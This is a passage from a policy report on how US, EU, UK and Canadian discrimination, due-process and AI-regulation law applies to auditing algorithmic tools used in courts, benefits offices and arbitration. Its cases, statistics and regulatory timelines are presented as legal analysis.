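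An auditor can produce evidence for each step when the practice is software. Rerunning logged cases without a suspect input can show how much that input contributes to the gap. Checking the tool's predictions against later outcomes tests its justification. Comparing the tool with other models can reveal one that is equally accurate but produces a smaller gap.

If the same test applied to benefits, the employer rule in the hypothetical office described earlier would almost certainly fail, because everyone the rule excluded was entitled to the money.

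The federal government now interprets Title VII much more narrowly. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that its disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional. The office's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that unequal results should lead to liability only when they suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. An employer would have to show only that a practice rationally served a valid purpose, and a worker would need specific evidence of an equally effective alternative.

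The opinion's main argument is that disparate-impact law pressures employers to discriminate to avoid lawsuits. Its example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held that the city had treated people differently because of race without a strong enough reason to expect it would lose a disparate-impact case.

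Anyone who repairs a tool after an audit faces the same risk. Setting a higher risk threshold for Black defendants would reduce a gap but would also be disparate treatment. A court might also treat Arnold and colleagues' method as disparate treatment. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. It relies partly on a dissenting opinion, so the law is less settled than its memorandum suggests. An agency would be safer removing an input because it fails to predict entitlement, and recording that reason, than removing it just to equalize the results.

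Courts don't have to accept this interpretation. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not change Title VII or end private claims or claims under state law. But the EEOC's own position is changing. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October 2026 that the agency had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines.

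### Title VI and the changes since 2025

Title VI of the same 1964 act matters more for courts and benefits offices. It prohibits discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. These include many state courts and the state offices that run unemployment insurance. Title VI does not cover programmes that federal agencies run themselves, such as Social Security disability benefits, but the constitutional rule does.

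The statute prohibits only intentional discrimination, but for decades federal agencies also had regulations against disparate impact. The Justice Department's regulation barred recipients of its funding from using "criteria or methods of administration" that had a discriminatory effect. A risk score or benefits tool could easily fit that description.

In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a woman challenged Alabama's policy of giving driving tests only in English. The Supreme Court held that private individuals could sue under Title VI for intentional discrimination but not to enforce the disparate-impact regulations. A claimant with evidence of disparate impact could still complain to a federal agency.

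That remaining route has now largely closed. On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to avoid using disparate-impact liability as far as possible (Executive Order 14281). The Department of Justice (2025) then deleted the relevant parts of its Title VI regulations without first seeking public comment, in a rule that took effect on December 10, 2025. The department argued that the regulations went beyond the statute and encouraged organizations to balance their results by race.

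Other departments followed with similar rules. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) published its rule in June, and the Education Department rescinded its standard in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). HR Dive reports that the Department of Labor has done the same. The Labor Department's change probably matters most for the Colorado and Nevada tools described in this report, because the department funds the administration of unemployment insurance.

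The immediate practical effect may be smaller than the legal one. The Department of Justice describes its enforcement of the disparate-impact rules since *Sandoval* as "minimal and sporadic". It made about 21,600 awards over four years but conducted just over 100 Title VI investigations and reviews of such funding between the 2020 and 2024 fiscal years. It does not know how many of those involved disparate impact alone. Still, an agency that buys an AI tool no longer risks losing funding from one of these departments because of an unintentional disparity.

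Agencies still have reasons to measure disparities. The Justice Department kept its requirement that recipients have racial and ethnic data available, and acknowledged that such data can help prove intentional discrimination. In guidance from July 2025, the attorney general also recommended that recipients check the racial impact of neutral criteria, which gives them a reason to study outcomes even though the new rule no longer makes them liable for unintended disparities. The law firm Pillsbury sees a tension between that guidance and the new rule.

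### Racial justice acts

The majority in *McCleskey* suggested that the defendant's arguments were better suited to legislatures than to courts. Kentucky passed a racial justice act in 1998 and North Carolina in 2009, both limited to the death penalty. North Carolina repealed its act in 2013. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 covers criminal cases much more broadly, and a later amendment extended it to people who had already been sentenced.

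Under California's Racial Justice Act, a defendant does not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. One part of the act applies when prosecutors charge people of one race more severely than similarly situated people of other races in the same county. Another applies the same comparison to sentences, and also covers differences based on the victim's race, which was the largest disparity in the Baldus study. Someone challenging a sentence that a judge chose with an AI tool could therefore rely on the pattern of sentences without tracing the disparity to anyone's intent.

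The evidence must show a "significant difference". Courts may consider statistical significance, but the act does not require it. Prosecutors can defend a disparity with race-neutral reasons, unless those reasons themselves result from racial bias. Defendants can therefore argue that a control variable reflects racial bias, such as an arrest record that is longer because police searched Black neighbourhoods more often.

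Appeal courts have made it fairly easy to start a claim. In *Young v. Superior Court* (2022), a California appeal court held that a defendant needs only a plausible factual basis to request the prosecution's records. To get a full hearing, the defendant must then show a "substantial likelihood" of a violation, which can be less than a 50% chance. In *Mosby v. Superior Court* (2024), a Black defendant facing the death penalty in Riverside County met this standard by combining county statistics with examples of people of other races who allegedly committed similar murders but did not face the death penalty.

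Winning a statistical claim is harder. Komarla cites a 2025 state committee memorandum that found only three cases in which a trial court had ruled on the merits of such a claim after a hearing. In two of them, the courts rejected the expert's methods and criticized the defence for giving no examples of people whom prosecutors had charged differently for similar conduct. But in *People v. Windom*, a Contra Costa County judge found in 2023 that prosecutors had violated the act in gang-related murder cases. Although the act allows statistical evidence, a defendant may therefore need to support even a good regression with individual examples.

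### Using a language model to prepare the evidence

Many defendants cannot afford a statistician. Komarla, whose platform analyses California prison records, tested whether a language model could help by explaining statistical results. A lawyer chooses a group of similar cases, such as Contra Costa robberies with a firearm enhancement, ordinary software calculates the statistics, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini writes a report on them for use in court. Komarla did not use the model for the calculations because earlier research had found that language models often got them wrong.

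The software compares how often two groups receive an outcome. One measure is relative risk, the probability in one group divided by the probability in the other, and another is the odds ratio, which divides the odds instead. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other receive a long sentence, the relative risk is 1.5 but the odds ratio is 2.25. Describing the first group as "2.25 times as likely" to receive a long sentence would confuse the odds ratio with relative risk, as happened in *McCleskey*.

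GPT-5-mini wrote 30 reports. Human evaluators with at least some advanced undergraduate training in statistics scored them from 0 to 1, and GPT-5-mini also graded its own work.

| What the evaluators checked | Human score | Model's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blames disparities on the system and not on a group's behaviour | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Explains what the data leave out | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Explains the p-value | 0.84 | 0.89 |
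| Reconciles different measures | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Explains the effect of sample size (odds ratio) | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Overall | 0.76 | 0.71 |

The weak score on sample size matters most in court, where a lawyer who quoted an uncertain estimate without its confidence interval would be easy to discredit. One comparison found that Mexican defendants had 1.89 times the odds of White defendants for an outcome involving property crimes, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.78 to 4.55. The data were therefore compatible with a large disparity, no disparity, or one in the opposite direction.

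The perfect score for blaming the system is less impressive because the instructions told GPT-5-mini to do that. Instructions can reasonably stop a report from suggesting that a racial group is naturally more criminal. But a difference in prison records does not show its cause, and a prosecutor could fairly object to a report whose explanation someone chose before seeing the results. It would be better to instruct the model to list the possible causes and say which ones the data can rule out.

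Komarla concludes that a lawyer should check each report before filing it. The study did not test whether the reports helped any defendant or whether a judge would accept one. GPT-5-mini was a small model. Newer models may explain statistics better, but they would still depend on the lawyer's choice of comparable cases.

### Indirect discrimination in Europe and Britain

European law generally makes disparities easier to challenge because claimants do not have to prove intent. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights considered the placement of Roma children in special schools for pupils with learning difficulties. In Ostrava, Roma children were about 27 times as likely as others to attend one. The court accepted statistics as initial evidence of indirect discrimination, so the government had to justify the difference.

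The Czech authorities relied partly on psychological tests designed for the majority population. The court found a danger of bias and concluded that the results could not justify the placements. The same reasoning could apply to a risk score or language model whose developers never checked whether it worked for a minority.

The European Convention on Human Rights prohibits discrimination only in connection with its other rights. These include liberty, a fair hearing and the protection of property, which can cover benefits. The prohibition can therefore apply to all the decisions in public courts and offices that this report's audits examine.

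The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits a neutral rule that puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The directive covers employment, social security and access to services, but not criminal sentencing. A claim against a welfare tool would therefore fit the directive much better than a claim against a bail score.

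The Equality Act 2010 sets a similar test in Britain. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the Home Office required staff to pass a skills test before promotion, and nobody knew why the pass rate for ethnic minority candidates was 40.3% of the rate for white candidates. The UK Supreme Court held that the candidates did not have to explain the gap, as long as they could show that the test put their group, and them, at a disadvantage. Someone who could show the same about an AI tool would not need to know how the model worked.

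The act exempts judicial functions, so a claimant could use it against a benefits office but not against a judge's decision. Most public authorities must also consider how their policies affect equality. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that a police force had breached this duty because it had not done enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court did not have to find that the software was biased.

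### Risk tools and Indigenous prisoners in Canada

The decision in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) also depended on a failure to test. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man in a federal prison, challenged five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people. Since 2000, the prison service had known about concerns over their accuracy for Indigenous prisoners, but it had not done the research to resolve those concerns.

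The Supreme Court of Canada ruled for Ewert under a statute that requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate. The Court rejected his equality claim under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms because there was not enough evidence that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk or led to harsher treatment.

Ewert therefore won on the duty to check the tools but lost the claim that required proof of a disparity. An audit could have supplied the missing evidence, but the prison service held most of the data. That makes a duty to test valuable, because the agency has to begin the research without waiting for the prisoner to complete it.

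### The four-fifths rule and two standard deviations

The four-fifths rule is one of two rules of thumb that American courts and agencies often use to decide whether a disparity is large enough to matter. Agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. The rule comes from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. The Office of Legal Counsel confirms that the guidelines were still in effect in June 2026, although it considers parts of them unlawful.

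The two-standard-deviation rule comes from *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about jury service in Texas. The county's population was 79.1% Mexican American, so random selection of 870 people for grand juries should have produced about 688 Mexican Americans. There were only 339. The standard deviation of a random draw is

√(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) = 12

so the shortfall of 349 people was about 29 standard deviations. The Supreme Court noted that, in large samples, a social scientist would doubt that selection was random if the difference was more than two or three. Courts soon applied the same idea to hiring. Two standard deviations correspond roughly to the 5% threshold for statistical significance.

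The rules measure different things. The four-fifths rule looks at the size of a gap and ignores how many people are in the sample, while the number of standard deviations depends heavily on the sample size. For two groups, it is

z = (a − b) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/m)]

where a and b are the approval rates, p is the approval rate for everyone, and n and m are the numbers of people in each group. The top row of this table is the hypothetical benefits office, and the other figures are also invented.

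| Group A approved | Group B approved | People per group | B's rate as a share of A's | Standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 50% | 100 | 71% | 2.9 |
| 70% | 50% | 20 | 71% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 49.5% | 100,000 | 99% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 49.5% | 1,000,000 | 99% | 7.1 |

A 20-point gap between groups of 20 people could easily be due to chance, while a half-point gap between groups of a million is almost certainly real but may be too small to matter in a disparate-impact claim. The guidelines allow for both situations, so neither rule is automatic.

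The result of the four-fifths rule also depends on whether the auditor compares approval rates or refusal rates. If a tool approves 98% of one group and 95% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 97% and the tool passes easily. But it refuses 2% of the first group and 5% of the second, so the second group's refusal rate is two and a half times as high. For bail and benefits, where the harm comes from refusal, the auditor should report both ratios.

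EU law sets no fixed percentage for how large a disparity must be. *Seymour-Smith* (1999) concerned a British rule that protected workers from unfair dismissal only after two years' service, a condition that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met. The European Court of Justice said this gap did not look large enough on its face, but that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for a long time.

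Software makes statistical significance particularly easy to obtain. In the earlier sentencing example, treating repeated runs as independent cases shrank the standard error from 0.14 months to 0.03. An average gap of 0.1 months, or three days, would then be more than three standard deviations from zero instead of less than one. The auditor could present this result in court as proof of discrimination when it might only reflect which files were chosen.

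Even when the calculations are correct, a very small gap can be statistically significant. With 20,000 files and one run per version, the standard error would be about 0.03 months, so a true gap of three days (about 0.1 months) would be significant. In a disparate-impact claim, a court might reasonably dismiss that gap as too small. A disparate-treatment claim is different, because the four-fifths rule does not allow a court to add three days to someone's sentence on the basis of race.

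## What fair procedure and AI rules require

A tool can treat every group alike and still be unlawful. If identical files get different answers equally often in every group, nobody has a discrimination claim, but the agency's procedure may be too unreliable to be fair. The law of fair procedure requires decisions to be reasonably accurate, and usually requires notice, reasons and an official who actually makes the decision. Newer AI laws add duties to test and document the software.

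### How an error rate enters the due process balance

The US Constitution forbids the government to take someone's liberty or property without "due process of law", and a benefit to which someone is legally entitled counts as property. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) sets the test for how much procedure is due. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972, a state agency concluded from medical reports that he was no longer disabled. It gave him its reasons and let him reply in writing, but the government stopped his payments without first holding a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him after weighing three factors:

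1. How much the person stands to lose.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong decision, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk.
3. The government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

An audit mainly provides evidence on the second factor. Suppose an office uses a tool to stop 10,000 people's benefits each year, and a review of a random sample finds that 6% of these decisions are wrong. Phoning each person first would cost $20 a call, or $200,000 a year. If a trial shows that the calls reduce the error rate to 2%, they prevent 400 mistakes at $500 each. Someone wrongly cut off might go without $3,000 while waiting for an appeal, so the case for phoning is strong. If the calls reduced the error rate only to 5.8%, each prevented mistake would cost $10,000. Judges are supposed to weigh these quantities, though they don't have to do the arithmetic.

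An auditor can include inconsistency in the balance even if nobody knows the right answers. Suppose the auditor runs each file through the tool twice and gets different yes-or-no answers on 8% of files. If the legal question has one correct answer, one of the two answers on each of those files must be wrong, so at least 4% of all the tool's answers are wrong. The true rate could be much higher, because both runs can give the same wrong answer. The calculation doesn't work for sentencing, where several terms may be lawful.

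The Court in *Mathews* was wary of statistics. The parties' reversal rates for the agency's decisions ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending largely on whether they counted all decisions or only appealed ones. Claimants could also add evidence on appeal, so a reversal didn't prove that the first decision was wrong on the evidence available at the time. A review of randomly chosen files avoids both problems. It also fits the Court's principle that procedural rules should depend on the risk of error in the general run of cases, not in rare exceptions.

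### *State v. Loomis*

Due process also gives defendants a right to a sentence based on accurate information. The leading case on risk scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He said he drove it only afterwards, and pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent.

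The report prepared for Loomis's sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk for pretrial, general and violent reoffending, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). The judge cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison.

Loomis argued that he could not check the scores' accuracy because the developer kept the formula secret. The court replied that he could check his answers to the questionnaire and his criminal record. Checking these would reveal wrong inputs, but would not show whether the formula made good predictions from correct ones. Loomis also objected that the scores described groups instead of him, and that they took gender into account. The court held that a judge could still sentence him as an individual by considering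 other factors, and that using gender made the scores more accurate.

All seven justices upheld the sentence, but they limited how judges may use COMPAS. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. The report they receive must warn them that the formula is secret, that the scores rest on group data, that studies have raised concerns about minority defendants, and that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

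These limits depend on judges knowing what influenced them. The sentencing judge said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, which helped defeat the appeal. But the war crimes experiment suggests that even a sincere statement like this is weak evidence. The warning might not help much either. A vignette experiment could test this by giving judges the same high score with and without the warning.

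Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The court had turned down the developer's request to file a brief.

The US Supreme Court asked for the federal government's views and then declined to hear the case in June 2017, so *Loomis* binds only Wisconsin's courts. Courts in other states have addressed the issue piecemeal. In *State v. Walls* (2017), a judge had used a risk assessment to set a defendant's probation conditions, and a Kansas appeals court held that the defendant was entitled to see all of it, including the questions and answers. In *State v. Guise* (2018), Iowa's Supreme Court left the due process question open because the defendant had not raised it at sentencing.

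### An unexplained formula in Idaho

A benefits formula fared much worse in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. Idaho's Medicaid programme used it to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Some people's budgets fell sharply, and their notices did not explain why. Idaho at first treated the formula as a trade secret.

When the claimants' lawyers obtained the details, they found that the state had discarded most of its records as incomplete or unreliable before fitting the formula to the rest. In 2016, a federal judge held that the budget tool was arbitrary and violated due process, because the formula was unreliable and people could not challenge a budget they did not understand.

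Loomis could argue about his sentence before a judge who had other reasons for it, but in Idaho the formula set the budget, so any error in the formula carried over into the decision. An audit would therefore have been much more useful to the Idaho claimants than a general warning about the tool's limits.

### Review for arbitrary action

US courts can also set aside a federal agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and most states have a similar rule. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court required agencies to consider the relevant data and give a rational explanation for their choices. An agency that adopted a tool without testing it, or ignored a bad test result, would struggle to meet this standard. An agency that treated two identical claims differently without a reason might also struggle.

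Courts generally judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time. This is a problem when software writes the reasons. For example, a referee may sign a draft from Nevada's tool that contains good reasons the referee never considered.

The Supreme Court held in *Morgan v. United States* (1936) that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the official must consider the evidence and arguments. But a later decision in the same dispute discouraged courts from questioning officials about how they made up their minds. Logs could provide evidence without such questioning. If they record that a referee approved a long ruling 20 seconds after opening it and never opened the evidence, a claimant may have a good argument that the referee didn't consider the evidence.

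### High-risk tools under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk and imposes duties before anyone uses the tool. In courts, the high-risk category covers AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, and AI that public authorities use to decide whether someone may receive or keep essential benefits or must repay them.

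The European Commission interprets these categories broadly in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026), a tool can be high-risk even if it only assists a judge and never recommends an outcome. Arbitration is usually covered because an award binds the parties, but mediation usually isn't covered.

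Article 6(3) exempts tools that play a minor role, such as performing a narrow procedural or preparatory task or improving work a person has already finished. Tools that profile people cannot use this exemption, so a risk score like COMPAS would not qualify. The first two columns of this table follow the draft guidelines, and the third adds problems an audit might find.

| What the tool does | Classification | Possible problem |
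| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafts a decision | High-risk | The draft anchors the judge |
| Extracts and groups facts from similar cases | High-risk | It omits facts that help one side |
| Transcribes speech | Outside the category | It makes more errors with some accents |
| Assigns cases | Outside the category | Some people wait longer |
| Searches evidence and builds a chronology | Outside the category | It misses badly written documents |
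| Checks a finished draft for anything overlooked | Exempt | It finds mistakes more often in some people's cases |

The classification depends on a tool's intended purpose, not its measured effects. Developers can therefore know a tool's classification in advance, but a transcription error can make someone lose a case just as a bad draft can. Courts should not treat a low-risk label as a reason to skip an audit. Providers that rely on the exemption must document why it applies and register the tool. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

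Wolters Kluwer's commentary criticizes the draft for treating arbitration institutions as if they decided disputes, when the arbitrators do. The criticism is weaker when an institution builds the tool itself, as the American Arbitration Association has done. The institution would then have duties as the tool's provider if the Act applied. The draft leaves open how far the Act applies to arbitrations outside the EU.

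### Bias testing, logs and human oversight

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk tools to use suitable data, check it for bias, and build tools that record events automatically and that a person can oversee. Overseers must be able to understand a tool's limits, override it and guard against relying on it too readily. Public bodies that use these tools must also assess their effect on fundamental rights. The Act does not set a maximum error rate or disparity.

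Users must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but that minimum is too short for many audits. The Utah bail trial followed defendants for two years. If the court had deleted its logs after six months, researchers could not have linked them to later arrests. An agency that wants to know whether its tool works will have to keep records longer, as far as data protection law allows.

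Testing for bias can require data about ethnicity or health, which EU law normally restricts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widened an exception for this testing to cover the agencies that use high-risk tools as well as the companies that provide them. They may use such data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They may therefore have to run a paired test with invented names first. A records study would be easier to justify if it examined a question the paired test could not answer, such as whether postcodes act as a proxy.

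The exception also forbids passing the sensitive data to other parties or letting them access it. An outside auditor may therefore have to write the analysis and let agency staff run it.

Most of these duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the EU adopted it in July 2026.

| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 27 July 2026 | The wider exception for using sensitive data to test for bias |
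| 2 December 2027 | The main duties for high-risk tools in justice, dispute resolution and benefits |
| 2 August 2030 | The same duties for older tools intended for public authorities |

Tools already in use before December 2027 are otherwise exempt unless their design changes significantly. A private arbitration provider could therefore launch a tool before that date, leave its design unchanged and never have to meet the main duties. A benefits office with an equally old tool would have to meet them by 2030.

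The technical standards meant to show companies how to comply are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk AI, which covers quality management.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards. A separate directive sets a similar rule for criminal courts.

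An agency might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person click "approve". The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in the *SCHUFA* case (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts, and a bank refused a loan to a woman with a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would owe the woman no explanation under this rule, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how the score worked.

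The same reasoning could apply to a benefits score, and an advice trial would provide good evidence of whether officials draw strongly on it. Agreement rates alone can mislead, because judges in the Wisconsin trial usually agreed with the tool even when they had not seen its advice.

The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not change Article 22.

### State laws and court rules in the United States

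The US has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires federal agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI and assess its impact. This category includes tools that are a main basis for decisions about benefits. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, but their chief AI officers can grant waivers. The memorandum doesn't apply to courts or states.

Colorado has the broadest state law. Holland & Knight (2026) report that the governor signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026. It replaced an earlier AI act that never took effect, and it applies from 1 January 2027. *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) covers decisions about eligibility for public benefits, but its list of covered areas omits bail, sentencing and court judgments. The coverage of benefits decisions doesn't by itself settle whether a state agency has the same duties as a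 private company that makes them.

According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the law applies when a tool's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. The organization using the tool must give notice. If the decision goes against someone, the organization must also describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. The person can have wrong facts corrected, but not predictions or scores. For example, a claimant could have a wrong number of employers corrected, but could not use this right to dispute how much weight the tool gave that number.

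It is hard to say whether this law would cover the Colorado unemployment office's question-drafting tool, because the trial didn't show whether the questions it drafts affect who gets benefits.

The state's detailed rules were still in draft in October 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the attorney general has promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations." The Chamber wants at least 12 months between the final rules and the compliance date.

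California's rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027, but they cover only businesses. Since January 2026, Texas has required state agencies to tell people when they are interacting with AI. A 2023 Connecticut law requires agencies and courts to keep an inventory of the AI systems they use, and is unusual in covering courts.

Courts mostly regulate their own use of AI. California's Rule 10.430 required every state court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy by December 2025. The policy must protect confidential information, prohibit unlawful discrimination and require staff to check AI output. But the rule covers judges only in work other than deciding cases. A separate, nonbinding standard covers their use of AI in deciding cases. Interim guidance for the federal courts, issued in July 2025, also permits AI but warns judges against delegating core judicial functions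 to it.

Judges have good reason to guard their independence, since a government that could inspect a judge's drafts might try to influence them. But a court can publish the results of a test on closed cases without revealing how any judge is deciding a pending one. Neither California's rule nor the federal guidance requires such a test.

### Setting aside an arbitration award

An arbitration award is much harder to challenge than a court judgment or a benefits decision. Due process generally restrains governments, not private arbitrators. The Federal Arbitration Act allows a court to set aside an award for fraud or corruption, evident partiality, serious procedural misconduct such as refusing to hear important evidence, or arbitrators exceeding their powers. A mistake about the facts or the law is normally not enough, and the Supreme Court held in *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008)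 that the parties cannot add to the Act's grounds by contract.

Most audit findings don't fit these grounds well. If a tool awards small companies 4 percentage points less than large ones on the same evidence, the losing company could call that partiality. But courts usually look for signs of bias in the arbitrator, such as an undisclosed business relationship, and may not accept an average from 300 test files as proof.

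The better argument is often that an arbitrator exceeded his powers by letting a chatbot decide a dispute the parties had appointed him to decide. The Canadian decision that set aside an award for overreliance on AI may have used similar reasoning. The argument would be weaker against the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, because both parties agree to the software in advance. A party challenging an award would probably have to show that the human arbitrator skipped the promised review, and the parties never see the draft that could prove it.

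Since courts can do so little afterwards, parties should ask for test results before they agree to use such a tool.

### Who can get access to test a tool

Trade secrecy is the best-known obstacle to an audit, but a paired test does not require access to the formula. If Loomis could have run a paired test, he could have shown how his score changed with his gender or age without learning the weights. A developer could still object that enough runs would let a competitor reconstruct the formula, but a court can limit the number of runs and order the expert to keep the results confidential.

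In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court gave a defendant's experts access to the source code of DNA software under a confidentiality order. A 2019 Idaho law prevents developers of pretrial risk tools from using trade secrecy to block a criminal defendant's request for information. In the EU, the Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a company claiming secrecy must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides what the person affected may see. The court also suggested that an adequate explanation could describe how different personal data would have changed the result, which a paired test measures.

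US benefits claimants can't count on similar treatment. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), a job-market expert in a disability case refused to hand over the private survey data behind her testimony. The Supreme Court held that this refusal did not automatically make her evidence insufficient. An agency could try to use the same argument to defend relying on a vendor's secret test data, although an expert can at least answer questions at a hearing.

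Sealed files present a different problem because juvenile, medical and unemployment records are confidential for good reasons, and removing names may not hide who someone is. The agency could keep the data on its own computers, as in the Colorado trial. An outside auditor could also send the agency invented files to run. These would expose nobody's records but might not resemble real cases closely enough.

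Vendors may forbid testing in their terms of use or bar customers from publishing the results. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal trial court concluded that researchers who broke websites' terms to test for discrimination would not commit a crime under the main US hacking statute. The websites could still close their accounts or sue for breach of contract. A public agency has more power than a researcher because it can refuse to buy the tool. Its contract should allow independent testing and publication, require notice of model changes, and give the agency its logs in a usable form. Colorado's new law adds some pressure on vendors because, according to Holland & Knight, it voids contract terms that make others pay for a party's own discriminatory use of automated decision-making.

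Without such a contract, few people can compel an audit. A US court can order disclosure or testing, but usually only after someone has sued or faces charges, and often only for that person's case. In the EU, national regulators will be able to demand documents and data about high-risk tools and, in some circumstances, the source code. Under the amended Article 77, equality bodies can obtain this documentation through the regulator. If the documentation is not enough to tell whether a tool breaches fundamental rights, they can ask the regulator to organize a test of the tool. A claimant has no such power under Article 77 and would have to persuade one of these bodies to act.
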